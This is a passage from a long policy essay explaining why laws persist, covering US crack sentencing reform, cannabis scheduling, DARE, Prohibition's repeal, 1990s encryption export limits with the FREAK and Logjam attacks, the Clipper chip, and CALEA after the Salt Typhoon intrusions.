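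Fear of blame probably affected how Congress passed the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010, which shortened sentences for crack offenses. The Senate approved it by unanimous consent and the House by voice vote, so opponents had no recorded votes to use against individual members.

### Who benefited from the change

The 2010 Act did not reopen existing sentences. The Commission made the matching change to its guidelines retroactive, but judges could not reduce those sentences below the old statutory minimums. Someone sentenced for dealing ten grams of crack in July 2010 kept a five-year minimum, while someone who dealt the same amount a few months later faced no minimum.

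Congress corrected this in the First Step Act of December 2018, which let people sentenced before August 2010 ask for the newer law's penalties. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act of 2018 Resentencing Provisions Retroactivity Data Report* (2022) counts 4,226 people whose sentences judges had reduced by September 2021. Among those with a known new prison term, the average sentence fell by about six years, from 282 months to 209. About 92 per cent of those who received reductions were Black. Their average age was 32 at the original sentencing and 46 when a judge reduced the sentence.

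Nearly two-thirds of the prisoners were in the highest criminal history category, and 46 per cent had received extra time for a weapon. A cautious politician might fear releasing such prisoners, yet the Act passed the Senate by 87 to 12 and the House by 358 to 36. Blame avoidance can delay a change without preventing it, especially when both parties share the responsibility.

The Act's other reductions, such as shorter terms for repeat drug offenders, apply only to later cases. Some judges tried to help earlier prisoners through compassionate release, a power to shorten a sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons". *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that the Supreme Court ruled in May 2026, in *Rutherford v. United States*, that the law doesn't allow this. In the article, Jacob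 Sullum argues that it makes no sense to keep people in prison under penalties that Congress has judged too severe. Changing only future sentences does make political sense, because legislators then don't release anyone.

### The EQUAL Act and the position in December 2026

The EQUAL Act would have removed the remaining sentencing disparity between crack and powder cocaine, including for people already in prison. President Biden's Justice Department supported it in June 2021 (Townhall, *Biden's DOJ Backs Bill Aimed at Ending Crack, Powder Cocaine Sentencing Disparity*, 2021), so a veto was unlikely. The House passed it that September by 361 to 66.

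Eleven Republican and 24 Democratic senators co-sponsored the bill, according to Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2024). Those Republicans and all 50 members of the Democratic caucus would have given it 61 votes, one more than it needed to end a filibuster, but it never reached the Senate floor. NCJA, an association of state criminal justice agencies, carried a report that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had made the bill a priority and that more than 30 groups later pressed him to try again.

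This is the clearest case against relying on vote counts alone. Some co-sponsors or Democrats might have withdrawn their support, in which case the pivotal senator did block the bill and the model holds. But the bill also faced other obstacles. The day after the House vote, Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, said it would "bring down the whole package" of criminal justice measures that he and Durbin were negotiating. A debate would also have taken scarce floor time and given opponents a chance to force votes on crime before the 2022 elections.

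Public opinion does not seem to have been the obstacle. Interrogating Justice's *The EQUAL Act* cites polling, published on Grassley's website, in which 74 per cent of the public, including 64 per cent of Republicans, supported ending the disparity. Weaver's theory suggests that such a majority may not reassure a senator, because people who support equal sentences in a poll can still blame whoever voted for the change when a released prisoner commits a murder.

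In December 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland advised federal prosecutors to handle crack cases under the powder guidelines. A memo like this can change sentences quickly, but a later attorney general can withdraw it just as fast. Supporters reintroduced the EQUAL Act in February 2023, and BillTrack50's *S524* (2023) shows that the Senate version never left committee and expired in January 2025. Durbin and the Republican Mike Lee introduced a broader sentencing bill in March 2026. GovInfo's *Smarter Sentencing Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee as the last action.

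The ratio now affects far fewer people than it did in the 1990s. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Crack Cocaine Trafficking* counts 472 federal crack trafficking cases in fiscal year 2025, down from 1,088 four years earlier. Seventy-three per cent of the people sentenced were Black, and the average sentence was 70 months. Roughly 100 people, about a fifth of the total, were convicted of an offense with a mandatory minimum, and judges could go below the minimum for a third of them.

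The 18-to-1 ratio also affects people who aren't subject to a mandatory minimum, because the sentencing guidelines still use it. The median crack case involved between 112 and 196 grams, and the guidelines treat 112 grams of crack like two kilograms of powder cocaine.

Pressure on Congress to act falls as the number of cases falls, and official attention has moved to another drug. The Commission's April 2026 drug amendment sets penalties for substances related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. Criminal Legal News, a magazine critical of long sentences, argues that public alarm is again leading to sweeping penalties that the Commission then builds into its guidelines.

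## How enforcement creates its own defenders in drug control

Blocked votes and fear of blame help explain why legislators leave a drug law alone, but people outside the legislature also work to keep it. Political scientists explain this by policy feedback, in which a policy creates budgets, jobs, firms and habits, and the people who depend on them then defend the policy. Pierson's 1993 article describes two ways this happens. A policy gives some groups money, which gives them both a reason and the means to lobby. It also shapes how people see a problem, so officers who have spent their careers on drug cases may come to regard arrests as the obvious response to drug use. Policies seldom build support for themselves among the wider public, so the effect is easier to find among organised groups than among voters.

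### Who would lose from repeal

The White House's *2026 National Drug Control Strategy Released* (2026) puts the federal drug control budget at $44 billion across 19 agencies. About half of that pays for treatment and prevention, so ending criminal penalties would threaten only part of the budget.

The High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas programme supports police in major trafficking regions. The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy, or ONDCP (2026), requested nothing for it in its 2027 budget, after receiving $298.6 million for it in each of the two previous years. In July the White House (2026) announced an additional $277 million, which it called the largest investment in the programme's history. ONDCP may have requested nothing only because the administration planned to move the grants elsewhere, since it also wanted to move Drug-Free Communities, which funds local prevention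 groups. According to CADCA (2026), a coalition of such groups, that move would have cut Drug-Free Communities from $109 million to $70 million.

Police grants have recovered from real cuts too. In 2008 Congress reduced the Byrne grants, which paid for many local drug task forces, from $520 million to $170 million. Sheriffs and narcotics officers campaigned against the cut, and the 2009 economic stimulus gave the programme $2 billion.

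Forfeiture gives police a more direct stake. Civil forfeiture lets them take property they suspect of a link to crime without convicting its owner. In 1984 Congress let the Justice Department keep the proceeds of what it seized and share up to 80 per cent with local police who had helped. Annual deposits in the department's forfeiture fund grew from $27 million in 1985 to more than $500 million in the early 1990s. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson found in 2007 that police made more drug arrests where they could keep more of what they seized. They also found that counties cut police budgets in response to the seizures, so county governments would also lose money from repeal.

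The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, has the largest count. Its *New Report Finds Civil Forfeiture Rakes in Billions Each Year* (2020) puts the total since 2000 at $68.8 billion or more, for all crimes, not only drugs. People whose property is taken often lose too little to make a challenge worthwhile. A later edition of the study, quoted in the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Report highlights major flaws of state civil forfeiture laws* (2026), estimates that contesting a simple case costs $3,300, more than the median cash forfeiture of $1,678.

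Even so, this constituency sometimes loses. New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture in 2015 with the support of Brad Cates, who once directed the Justice Department's forfeiture office. *Civil Asset Forfeiture*, an opinion column in The Daily Signal, reports that Cates helped write the federal forfeiture laws and now says they did not reduce drug sales. Most states have kept civil forfeiture, and the Institute for Justice's *Policing for Profit* gives 35 states and the federal government a D+ or lower for their forfeiture laws.

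Drug-testing firms depend on how the law classifies drugs. President Reagan's 1986 order for drug testing of federal employees defined illegal drugs as those in Schedules I and II, the two strictest of the five categories in federal drug law. If cannabis moved to Schedule III, that definition would no longer cover it. When the government moved part of the cannabis market there in April 2026, the National Drug and Alcohol Screening Association went to court to stop it. *Clearing the Haze* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists an addiction recovery clinic and a pharmaceutical company among the other challengers. According to Frantz Ward's *Two Months Out* (2026), the pharmaceutical company objects that the 2026 order favours state-licensed sellers over drug developers who followed the federal rules.

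These lawsuits are good evidence that some groups have a stake in the old classification, but they don't prove that those groups are why it lasted. The challengers may also believe that looser rules would harm people.

### How cannabis reached Schedule I

The federal ban on cannabis began as a tax. In the 1930s newspapers linked the drug to Mexican immigrants, murder and insanity, and Harry Anslinger, the head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, collected and publicised the most gruesome cases. The best known was that of Victor Licata, a young man in Florida who killed his family with an axe in 1933, a year after police had tried to have him committed as insane.

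At the 1937 hearings on the Marihuana Tax Act, William Woodward of the American Medical Association objected that Congress was relying on newspaper reports and that neither the Bureau of Prisons nor the Children's Bureau had supplied any evidence. When a member asked on the House floor whether the association supported the bill, a colleague said it did. The act required anyone who handled cannabis to register and pay a tax, which was $1 an ounce on transfers to registered buyers and $100 an ounce on transfers to anyone else.

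Scholars disagree about what drove Anslinger. The sociologist Donald Dickson argued in 1968 that the Bureau needed a new enemy because its budget was shrinking. Others, including the historian David Musto, found that Anslinger was at first reluctant to take on marijuana, which grew wild across the country, and gave way to pressure from officials in the Southwest. If Musto is right, the Bureau began defending the law after it had the law to enforce, which is the usual order in policy feedback.

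The tax lasted 32 years. Customs officers caught the psychologist Timothy Leary with cannabis at the Texas border in 1965, and a court convicted him under the Act. In *Leary v. United States* (1969) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because paying the tax would have meant confessing to a crime under state law. But the ruling left Congress free to ban the drug directly, which it did a year later in the Controlled Substances Act.

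Congress put cannabis in Schedule I, the category for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, but meant the placement to be provisional. Roger Egeberg, a senior health official, had advised keeping cannabis there at least until ongoing studies were complete, and the Act set up a commission to examine the drug. Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania, chaired the commission, and President Nixon appointed most of its members.

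In March 1972 the commission recommended that possessing cannabis for private use, or giving away small amounts, should no longer be a crime, while growing or selling it for profit should remain one. Nixon had already said he would not follow advice to legalise. The Act did not require anyone to revisit the schedule after the report, so cannabis kept its provisional placement.

### How the rule blocked the evidence against it

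Researchers need a special registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to study a Schedule I drug. Until 2021, the only legal domestic supply of cannabis for research also came from a single farm at the University of Mississippi. The farm worked under contract to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, which focuses mainly on the harm drugs do. Lyle Craker, a plant scientist in Massachusetts, applied in 2001 to grow cannabis for medical trials. A DEA administrative judge recommended approval in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009.

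The DEA also decided what counted as an accepted medical use. Under a test it adopted in 1992, a drug needed adequate, well-controlled trials showing that it worked. The controls on marijuana made such trials slow and expensive, and the DEA then cited the shortage of trials as a reason to keep the controls, most recently in 2016. Reformers had asked for a lower schedule as early as 1972. In 1988 the DEA's chief administrative law judge, Francis Young, agreed with them, but the agency's administrator overruled him, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 1994.

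The DEA had a reasonable argument that the evidence for smoked cannabis was weak. Schedule I also didn't make research impossible. A company took a purified cannabis extract for severe epilepsy through the required trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2018. But that company could expect to profit from a patented medicine, and nobody had a similar reason to pay for trials of the plant itself. The extra cost of Schedule I was therefore a bigger obstacle to trials of the plant.

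A different definition of "currently accepted medical use" ended the impasse. In August 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services recommended moving cannabis to Schedule III after asking whether doctors were already using it widely and whether credible evidence supported some of those uses. It counted more than 30,000 practitioners and six million registered patients in state programmes. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2024 that the DEA's older test was too narrow. Kreit (2026) goes further, arguing from the history of the drug laws that the DEA had always misread the phrase. The states had produced the new evidence by disregarding the federal rule, which a regulated company or laboratory can rarely risk doing.

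Cannabis research has become easier in stages. The government dropped an extra federal review of cannabis studies in 2015 and began licensing other growers in 2021, and Congress passed a law in 2022 to speed up approvals. Since April 2026, researchers have been able to use cannabis from state-licensed sellers without breaking federal drug law, but the special registration rules for cannabis research still apply (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026).

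### The treaties as an outside veto

Three United Nations conventions limit how far a national legislature can change its drug laws. The 1961 convention obliges governments to restrict cannabis, coca and opium to medical and scientific purposes. The 1971 convention extends controls to other drugs, including THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. The 1988 convention requires governments to criminalize possession for personal use, within the limits of their constitutions. Nearly every country has joined all three, and any member can object to an amendment, which adds foreign governments to the pivots in Krehbiel's model.

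Bolivia tested this over the chewing of coca leaf, an Andean custom that the 1961 convention was supposed to end. In 2009 it proposed deleting the relevant clause, but the United States and more than a dozen other governments objected, which was enough to block the amendment. Bolivia then left the convention and applied to rejoin with a reservation that allowed chewing. Blocking the reservation would have taken objections from a third of the parties, or 62 countries. Much the same group objected as before, but it numbered only 15, so Bolivia had rejoined with its exception by early 2013.

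Uruguay legalised cannabis in December 2013 without leaving the UN drug conventions. Its government argued that regulation served the conventions' health aims and that human rights obligations came first. Before Canada's law took effect in 2018, Foreign Minister Chrystia Freeland openly told senators that legalisation would contravene some of the country's treaty obligations. The UN's drug control board criticised both countries, but neither faced a formal penalty.

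The drug treaties do little to stop a government that is willing to put up with criticism. They matter more when a country writes them into its own law, as the United States did. The Controlled Substances Act requires the attorney general to control a drug as the treaties require, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1977 that this kept cannabis in Schedule I or II. Officials could therefore cite the treaties as a reason they could not move cannabis to a less restrictive schedule.

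### From the 2023 recommendation to December 2026

The Biden administration proposed moving all cannabis to Schedule III in May 2024. Attorney General Garland signed the proposal, although the DEA normally handles scheduling. According to the Drug Policy Alliance (2026), a reform group, an appeal over alleged improper communications prevented a hearing planned for January 2025, and the judge retired that August. President Trump ordered officials to finish the process in December 2025.

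On 23 April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used the treaty clause to move cannabis under a state medical licence, and FDA-approved products containing cannabis, to Schedule III. The clause lets an attorney general choose a drug's schedule by order, without the usual findings or hearing. Relying on the 2024 legal opinion, Blanche decided that Schedule III would satisfy the treaties if the government added import and export permits and kept its production quotas. The Justice Department said the order would make research easier. Challengers argue, among other things, that the 1977 ruling forbids it.

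The order also created supporters of the new arrangement. Businesses selling Schedule I or II drugs cannot deduct ordinary expenses from their federal taxes, so the order gave state-licensed medical sellers a large tax cut. By late October the DEA had registered more than 900 medical cannabis businesses in seven states and rejected applications in at least six states and Washington, D.C. (Angell 2026, *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections*). When the agency tried to impose new restrictions on applicants, a group of companies sued. By 25 November an appeals court had temporarily blocked the restrictions (Angell 2026, *Federal Court Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Rules*), though the DEA can still pursue orders against individual businesses (Gilmore 2026, *Court Pauses DEA's November 29 Deadline. What California Operators Need to Know*).

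Moving the rest of the market requires the ordinary procedure, which favours opponents of change because only people whom a proposal would harm can take part in the hearing. The DEA chose seven participants, all of whom appeared to oppose the move, according to Ropes & Gray. The agency turned away at least some supporters for failing to show that the change would hurt them. Testimony ended in the summer. In October the judge refused opponents' request to reopen the hearing after a congressional watchdog found gaps in the government's procedures, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026). NORML campaigns for legalisation and was among the groups the DEA had excluded.

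This is the position in early December 2026:

| | Federal status |
|---|---|
| Cannabis under a state medical licence | Schedule III since 28 April 2026; sellers must register with the DEA |
| FDA-approved products containing cannabis | Schedule III, unless an earlier decision gave the product another status |
| Recreational and unlicensed cannabis | Schedule I |
| Proposal to move all cannabis to Schedule III | Final briefs filed in November; the judge has yet to make a recommendation |
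| Court challenge to the April order | Undecided; in September the court declined to suspend the order |

Even moving all cannabis to Schedule III would leave recreational sales illegal under federal law. It would also leave the mandatory minimum sentences in place, because Congress wrote the weights that trigger them into the statute, as it did with crack.

### DARE, the school programme that outlived its evaluations

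The Los Angeles police department and schools started Drug Abuse Resistance Education, or DARE, together in 1983. Uniformed officers gave 17 weekly lessons to children of about eleven, covering drugs, self-esteem and ways to refuse an offer. Congress soon amended the federal drug education law to reserve part of each governor's grant money for such programmes, and named DARE as an example. By the mid-1990s about three-quarters of American school districts used DARE.

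Early evaluations of DARE were negative. In 1994 Susan Ennett and colleagues combined eight studies comparing DARE pupils with others. They reported effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups as a fraction of the normal spread among individuals.

| Outcome | Average effect of DARE |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about drugs | 0.42 |
| Social skills | 0.19 |
| Attitude towards the police | 0.13 |
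| Attitude towards drugs | 0.11 |
| Self-esteem | 0.06 |
| Drug use | 0.06 |

If 30 in 100 pupils would otherwise use a drug, an effect of 0.06 lowers that to about 28. More interactive courses had an effect of about 0.18, which lowers it to roughly 24. In 2004 Steven West and Keri O'Neal combined 11 studies and found an effect of 0.023, which they could not distinguish from zero. Donald Lynam and colleagues had followed about 1,000 Kentucky pupils for ten years and also found no benefit. Dennis Rosenbaum and Gordon Hanson's six-year study in Illinois found slightly more drug use among suburban pupils who had taken the course.

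DARE continued anyway, partly because its largest cost was officers' time. Local police budgets absorbed that cost, so legislatures had no single large sum to cut. Another reason is that schools valued things the trials did not treat as the main result. Sarah Birkeland and colleagues asked local officials in 2005 why they had kept the course. Many said they had never expected it to stop drug use and liked the relationship it built between children and police. Some trusted their own experience over the studies, or thought the findings did not apply to their town. The first reason is respectable, and the 0.13 effect on attitudes towards the police gives it some support, but Congress had provided the money for a different purpose.

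In 1998 the Department of Education began requiring evidence of effectiveness for its drug education grants, and DARE responded by changing what it taught. A foundation gave $13.7 million for a new curriculum and a large trial, but Zili Sloboda and colleagues reported in 2009 that, among pupils who were not drinking or smoking at the start, those who took the course were somewhat more likely to do so later. DARE then adopted *keepin' it REAL*, a course developed separately by university researchers. Theodore Caputi and Thomas McLellan objected in 2017 that the supporting trials were mostly of older pupils in the American Southwest, while DARE mainly taught younger children across the country. DARE had replaced its lessons twice, but the organisation and its officers remained.

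### Why alcohol prohibition ended after 13 years

Legal obstacles alone do not determine how long a policy lasts. Alcohol prohibition was legally harder to repeal than any of these policies. It was imposed by a constitutional amendment that took effect in 1920, and repealing it required two-thirds of both chambers of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard, who had helped to write the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but the amendment was repealed in 1933.

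Revenue was one difference. Before the federal income tax began in 1913, alcohol taxes had supplied roughly a third of federal income. Income tax receipts fell by about two-thirds between 1930 and 1933, during the Depression, and repeal offered a way to replace the lost revenue. By 1934 alcohol taxes brought in about 9 per cent of federal revenue.

Alcohol also had far more users than cannabis. Many adults had drunk legally before 1920, and drinking itself never became a federal crime. Few Americans in 1937 had any experience of cannabis to compare with Anslinger's stories, and in 1969 only 4 per cent told Gallup they had tried it.

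Drinkers also had organised allies. Brewers, distillers, hotels and trade unions wanted the legal industry back. Wealthy businessmen, including the du Pont brothers, financed a campaign for repeal, partly because they hoped alcohol taxes would lower their own taxes. Pauline Sabin's women's organisation claimed more than a million members, which made it harder for supporters of the ban to present themselves as speaking for mothers and families. A few thousand federal agents and the bootleggers had an interest in keeping the ban. The bootleggers profited most from it, but they could hardly lobby for it because their business was illegal.

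Finally, reformers found a way around the state legislatures, where rural districts that favoured prohibition were overrepresented. Congress sent the repeal amendment to special state conventions, the only time it has used that method. Voters chose delegates who had declared for or against repeal, and about 73 per cent voted for it. State legislators did not have to vote on the amendment itself, which fits Weaver's account of politicians who pass difficult decisions to someone else.

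All four differences favoured the repeal of Prohibition, so we can't tell from this one case which mattered most. Without the Depression, repeal might have taken much longer. But a route around the legislature seems to matter even without a fiscal emergency, since 15 of the 24 states that had legalised recreational cannabis by April 2026 did so by popular vote. Federal law has no such vote. The federal revenue incentive is also weaker than it was in 1933, because moving cannabis to Schedule III cuts the taxes that sellers pay and adds no excise to replace them.

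## How encryption controls were built into machines

US export rules imposed weak encryption in the 1990s. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but about a quarter of secure web servers still accepted the weak encryption in 2015, because programmers had written it into their software and few people had taken it out. After 2000 it had no defenders like the police forces, testing firms and drug companies that have defended drug laws in Congress and in court.

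### Key length and the export limits

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. A key of 40 bits (binary digits) has 2^40 possible values, and each extra bit doubles the total. The simplest attack is to try every key, so a cipher's strength depends on how long that takes.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a million a second | At a trillion a second |
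|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits | 2^56, about 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 20 hours |
| 128 bits | 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^19 years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. In the mid-1990s, a university could test a million keys a second. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message that the export version of the Netscape browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key. It took him eight days. Three years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

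A browser and a website must also agree on a key, which they do with public-key methods such as RSA and Diffie-Hellman. An attacker breaks these methods by solving a mathematical problem instead of trying every key, so they need much longer numbers. Export versions could use only 512 bits, a length that mathematicians first broke for RSA in 1999.

The United States had restricted exports of encryption since the Cold War. Its main users then were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the government classed encryption with weapons. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to sell it to everyone. Officials agreed in 1992 to give quick approval to exports with keys of up to 40 bits. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes the aim as encryption strong enough for everyday use but still breakable by the US government.

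The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in three steps. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the weapons list and allowed 56-bit exports for two years if companies promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

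Software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign rivals, who already sold strong encryption. More than half of the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the limits, but Congress never had to pass it because the limits were in regulations that the executive branch could rewrite. That made them easier to repeal than the gram thresholds for crack, which were in a statute.

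### FREAK and Logjam

The export rules shaped the standard that protects web connections, first called SSL and later TLS. Its designers had to serve both American and foreign users, so they included weak "export" modes alongside the strong ones. When a browser connects to a website, it lists the modes it supports, and the two sides are supposed to settle on the strongest they share.

A 2006 revision of the standard deprecated the export modes. But software makers kept the old code so their products would still work with older ones (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, *A Messy State of the Union*, 2017). This seemed harmless because modern browsers no longer requested the weak modes.

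In early 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues found a way to make browsers use them anyway. The attack, which they called FREAK, requires control of some part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a public Wi-Fi hotspot. It works like this:

1. The browser asks the website for ordinary RSA encryption.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and asks the website for export RSA instead.
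3. The website replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its genuine certificate.
4. The browser never asked for a weak key and should reject it, but a bug in several widely used programs makes it accept.
5. The attacker breaks the key, and can then read and alter everything that passes between the two.

By 2015, breaking such a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing, according to *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017). Many servers kept the same weak key for days, so an attacker could break it beforehand.

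Logjam, which researchers announced that May, attacked the Diffie-Hellman method. In this method, the browser and the website each choose a secret number, combine it with a large prime that both know, and exchange the results. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, pointed out that most of the work of recovering those secrets depends only on the prime. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, they could break each connection that used it in about 70 seconds. As with FREAK, the attacker changes the browser's request. The website signs its weak prime but not the name of the mode it belongs to, so the browser can't detect the change.

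| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Why browsers accepted the weak mode | Bugs in particular programs | A flaw in the TLS standard |
| Work for the attacker | About seven hours for each server key | One week for each prime, then about a minute for each connection |
| Share of the million most popular sites with HTTPS (secure connections) | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| Share of HTTPS servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 3.4% |

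The FREAK shares come from scans by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). They also published a list of popular sites that still accepted export RSA a week after the announcement, including those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan.

FREAK also put an election in the Australian state of New South Wales at risk. The state's online voting system, which handled about 280,000 ballots in March 2015, loaded a visitor-counting script from an outside company's server. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) shows that this server was open to FREAK, so an attacker could have replaced the script with one that changed votes. Officials fixed the problem during voting. The researchers showed that these attacks would work but did not show that anyone had used them.

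The effect of the 512-bit limit also changed while the number stayed the same, which political scientists call policy drift. Adrian and colleagues observe that officials chose these key sizes so that only the National Security Agency could break them. Twenty years later, anyone with $100 could break an RSA key of that size.

### Why the weak modes were still there

The weak modes lasted mainly because new copies of the software still included them, since few web servers from 2000 can still have been running in 2015. Developers of Apache, one of the most popular web server programs, wrote a 512-bit export prime into its code in 2005, five years after the government had relaxed the rules. Adrian and colleagues found that prime on about 564,000 servers with trusted certificates. Because so many sites shared it, one week of calculation was enough to attack 82 per cent of the vulnerable popular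 sites.

A weak mode lasts longer if replacement servers inherit it. Suppose every server has the weak mode at the start and owners replace a quarter of their servers each year. If no replacement has the weak mode, about 1 per cent of servers still have it after 15 years. If half the replacements for weak servers inherit it, 13 per cent still have it.

Repealing a rule does not remove it from the products, technical standards and contracts that already include it. Someone has to replace each copy and correct the templates used to make new ones. A website's owner has little reason to do this while the old feature causes no visible trouble. This differs from the path dependence in Arthur's model, where switching becomes expensive. Removing the export modes could take only minutes, but nothing had drawn most owners' attention to them.

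Publicity quickly made some groups of servers safer from FREAK. By the last count that Durumeric and colleagues published, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were vulnerable had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent. Among the million most popular sites, it had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. A handful of browser makers could protect most users by refusing weak keys, and did so within weeks or months, but fixing the servers depended on thousands of separate owners.

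In March 2016 researchers announced a third attack, which used the 40-bit modes of an even older protocol. Up-to-date browsers no longer used that protocol, but a third of HTTPS servers were vulnerable. Adrian told Threatpost that only about 1 per cent of servers still accepted export Diffie-Hellman, but that the older software could be harder to find because a copy might be on a different server or in another country.

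Outdated code can also come from software makers' own choices. Many systems used 1024-bit primes, which no export rule required, because they had once seemed strong enough. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could break primes of this size, and that breaking the most common one would open 18 per cent of popular HTTPS sites to eavesdropping. The export modes, by contrast, were deliberately weak from the start, so the users who inherited them gained only compatibility with old products.

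### The Clipper chip

The government abandoned another encryption measure from the same period before it spread. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device the National Security Agency had designed to scramble telephone calls. Its 80-bit key was far stronger than the export limit allowed. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock each chip, and would release it to police with legal authority for a wiretap.

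The public could choose whether to use the chip. Officials hoped that government orders would make it cheap and common, but the FBI was by far the largest buyer of the one notable product, a telephone scrambler made by AT&T. Foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the plan.

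The chip also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a block of data that let police identify the chip, and this block was protected against forgery by a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try fake blocks until the chip accepted one, usually within an hour or so, and then make calls that police could not unlock.

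The Clipper chip project was effectively dead by 1996. It was easy to end because no phone network depended on the chip and few companies had built products around it. The government did not withdraw the chip's federal standard until 2015, but by then the standard had no practical effect. By contrast, the export limits on encryption still had practical effects after the government relaxed them.

The Clipper chip was unpopular, flawed and optional, and any of these could have caused its failure, so the case doesn't prove that an installed base decides whether a measure lasts. But the lack of users explains why the chip disappeared so completely. Officials kept pursuing the underlying idea through the 1996 export rules, which let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in key recovery.

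### How telephone networks came to include wiretap systems

Congress took a different approach to telephone companies. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to build networks that allow lawful wiretaps. Carriers must be able to isolate a customer's communications, identify who is calling whom, and deliver both to the government, unobtrusively and while protecting everyone else's privacy.

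The Act does not let police dictate how carriers design their equipment. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. This gives engineers some freedom but gives every carrier a reason to buy equipment that meets the same standard. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. Manufacturers added interception functions to their switches and routers, and firms such as Subsentio and SS8 built businesses that help carriers meet the requirements and handle court orders.

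In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phones. The Act was written for telephone switches, but it also covers any service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, and the FCC decided that these services now did. Congress did not vote on the extension, and a federal appeals court upheld it in 2006.

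Manufacturers sell the same equipment around the world, and many other countries have similar requirements, so interception functions are also installed in networks that do not use them. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly switched on such functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the full interception package, but a software update from the manufacturer, Ericsson, had installed part of it.

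Repealing CALEA would therefore not remove wiretap functions from existing networks. Carriers would have to replace or disable these functions one by one, and most would have little reason to, since courts could still order them to help with wiretaps, as courts did before 1994.

### Salt Typhoon and the response

In September 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American telephone companies. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) reports that at least eight were breached. The hackers took data from presidential campaigns, and in November 2024 federal agencies disclosed that the group had also copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

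Critics of CALEA had warned for decades that spies could also use a system built for police. The intrusions partly support them, because the material connected with wiretaps was valuable to the hackers once they were inside. But according to the FCC, the hackers got in through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, which would have existed without CALEA.

The FCC first responded in January 2025, five days before the change of administration, by ruling that CALEA, the wiretap law, already required carriers to protect their whole networks from unlawful interception. It reasoned that an intruder who enters through an office computer can move on to the surveillance systems. Carriers would therefore probably need to take measures such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. The FCC also proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to write security plans.

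Three industry associations asked the FCC to reverse the ruling, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed their request. Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal on 20 November 2025. It argued that Congress had required carriers to allow lawful wiretaps in one part of their networks, not to manage their whole networks in a particular way. It also said carriers had already agreed to fix flaws faster and share more information.

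The FCC voted 2 to 1 to rescind its declaratory ruling on CALEA, according to USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), in which trade associations called the ruling counterproductive. Commissioner Gomez dissented, replying in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the hack had shown how few incentives companies have to fix security weaknesses.

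The duty to provide wiretaps has lasted 32 years, while the broader duty to secure the network lasted ten months. A change of administration and opposition from the carriers explain much of the difference, and the legal objection to the ruling was serious. The ruling was also easier to reverse because it was so new. Carriers had not yet bought equipment or hired staff specifically to comply with it, so no firm's business depended on keeping it.

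Congress is considering a milder replacement. In September 2026, senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary security practices within 18 months and review them every two years (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Officials told reporters that Salt Typhoon was still a threat, and some worried that public apathy had weakened support for binding rules.

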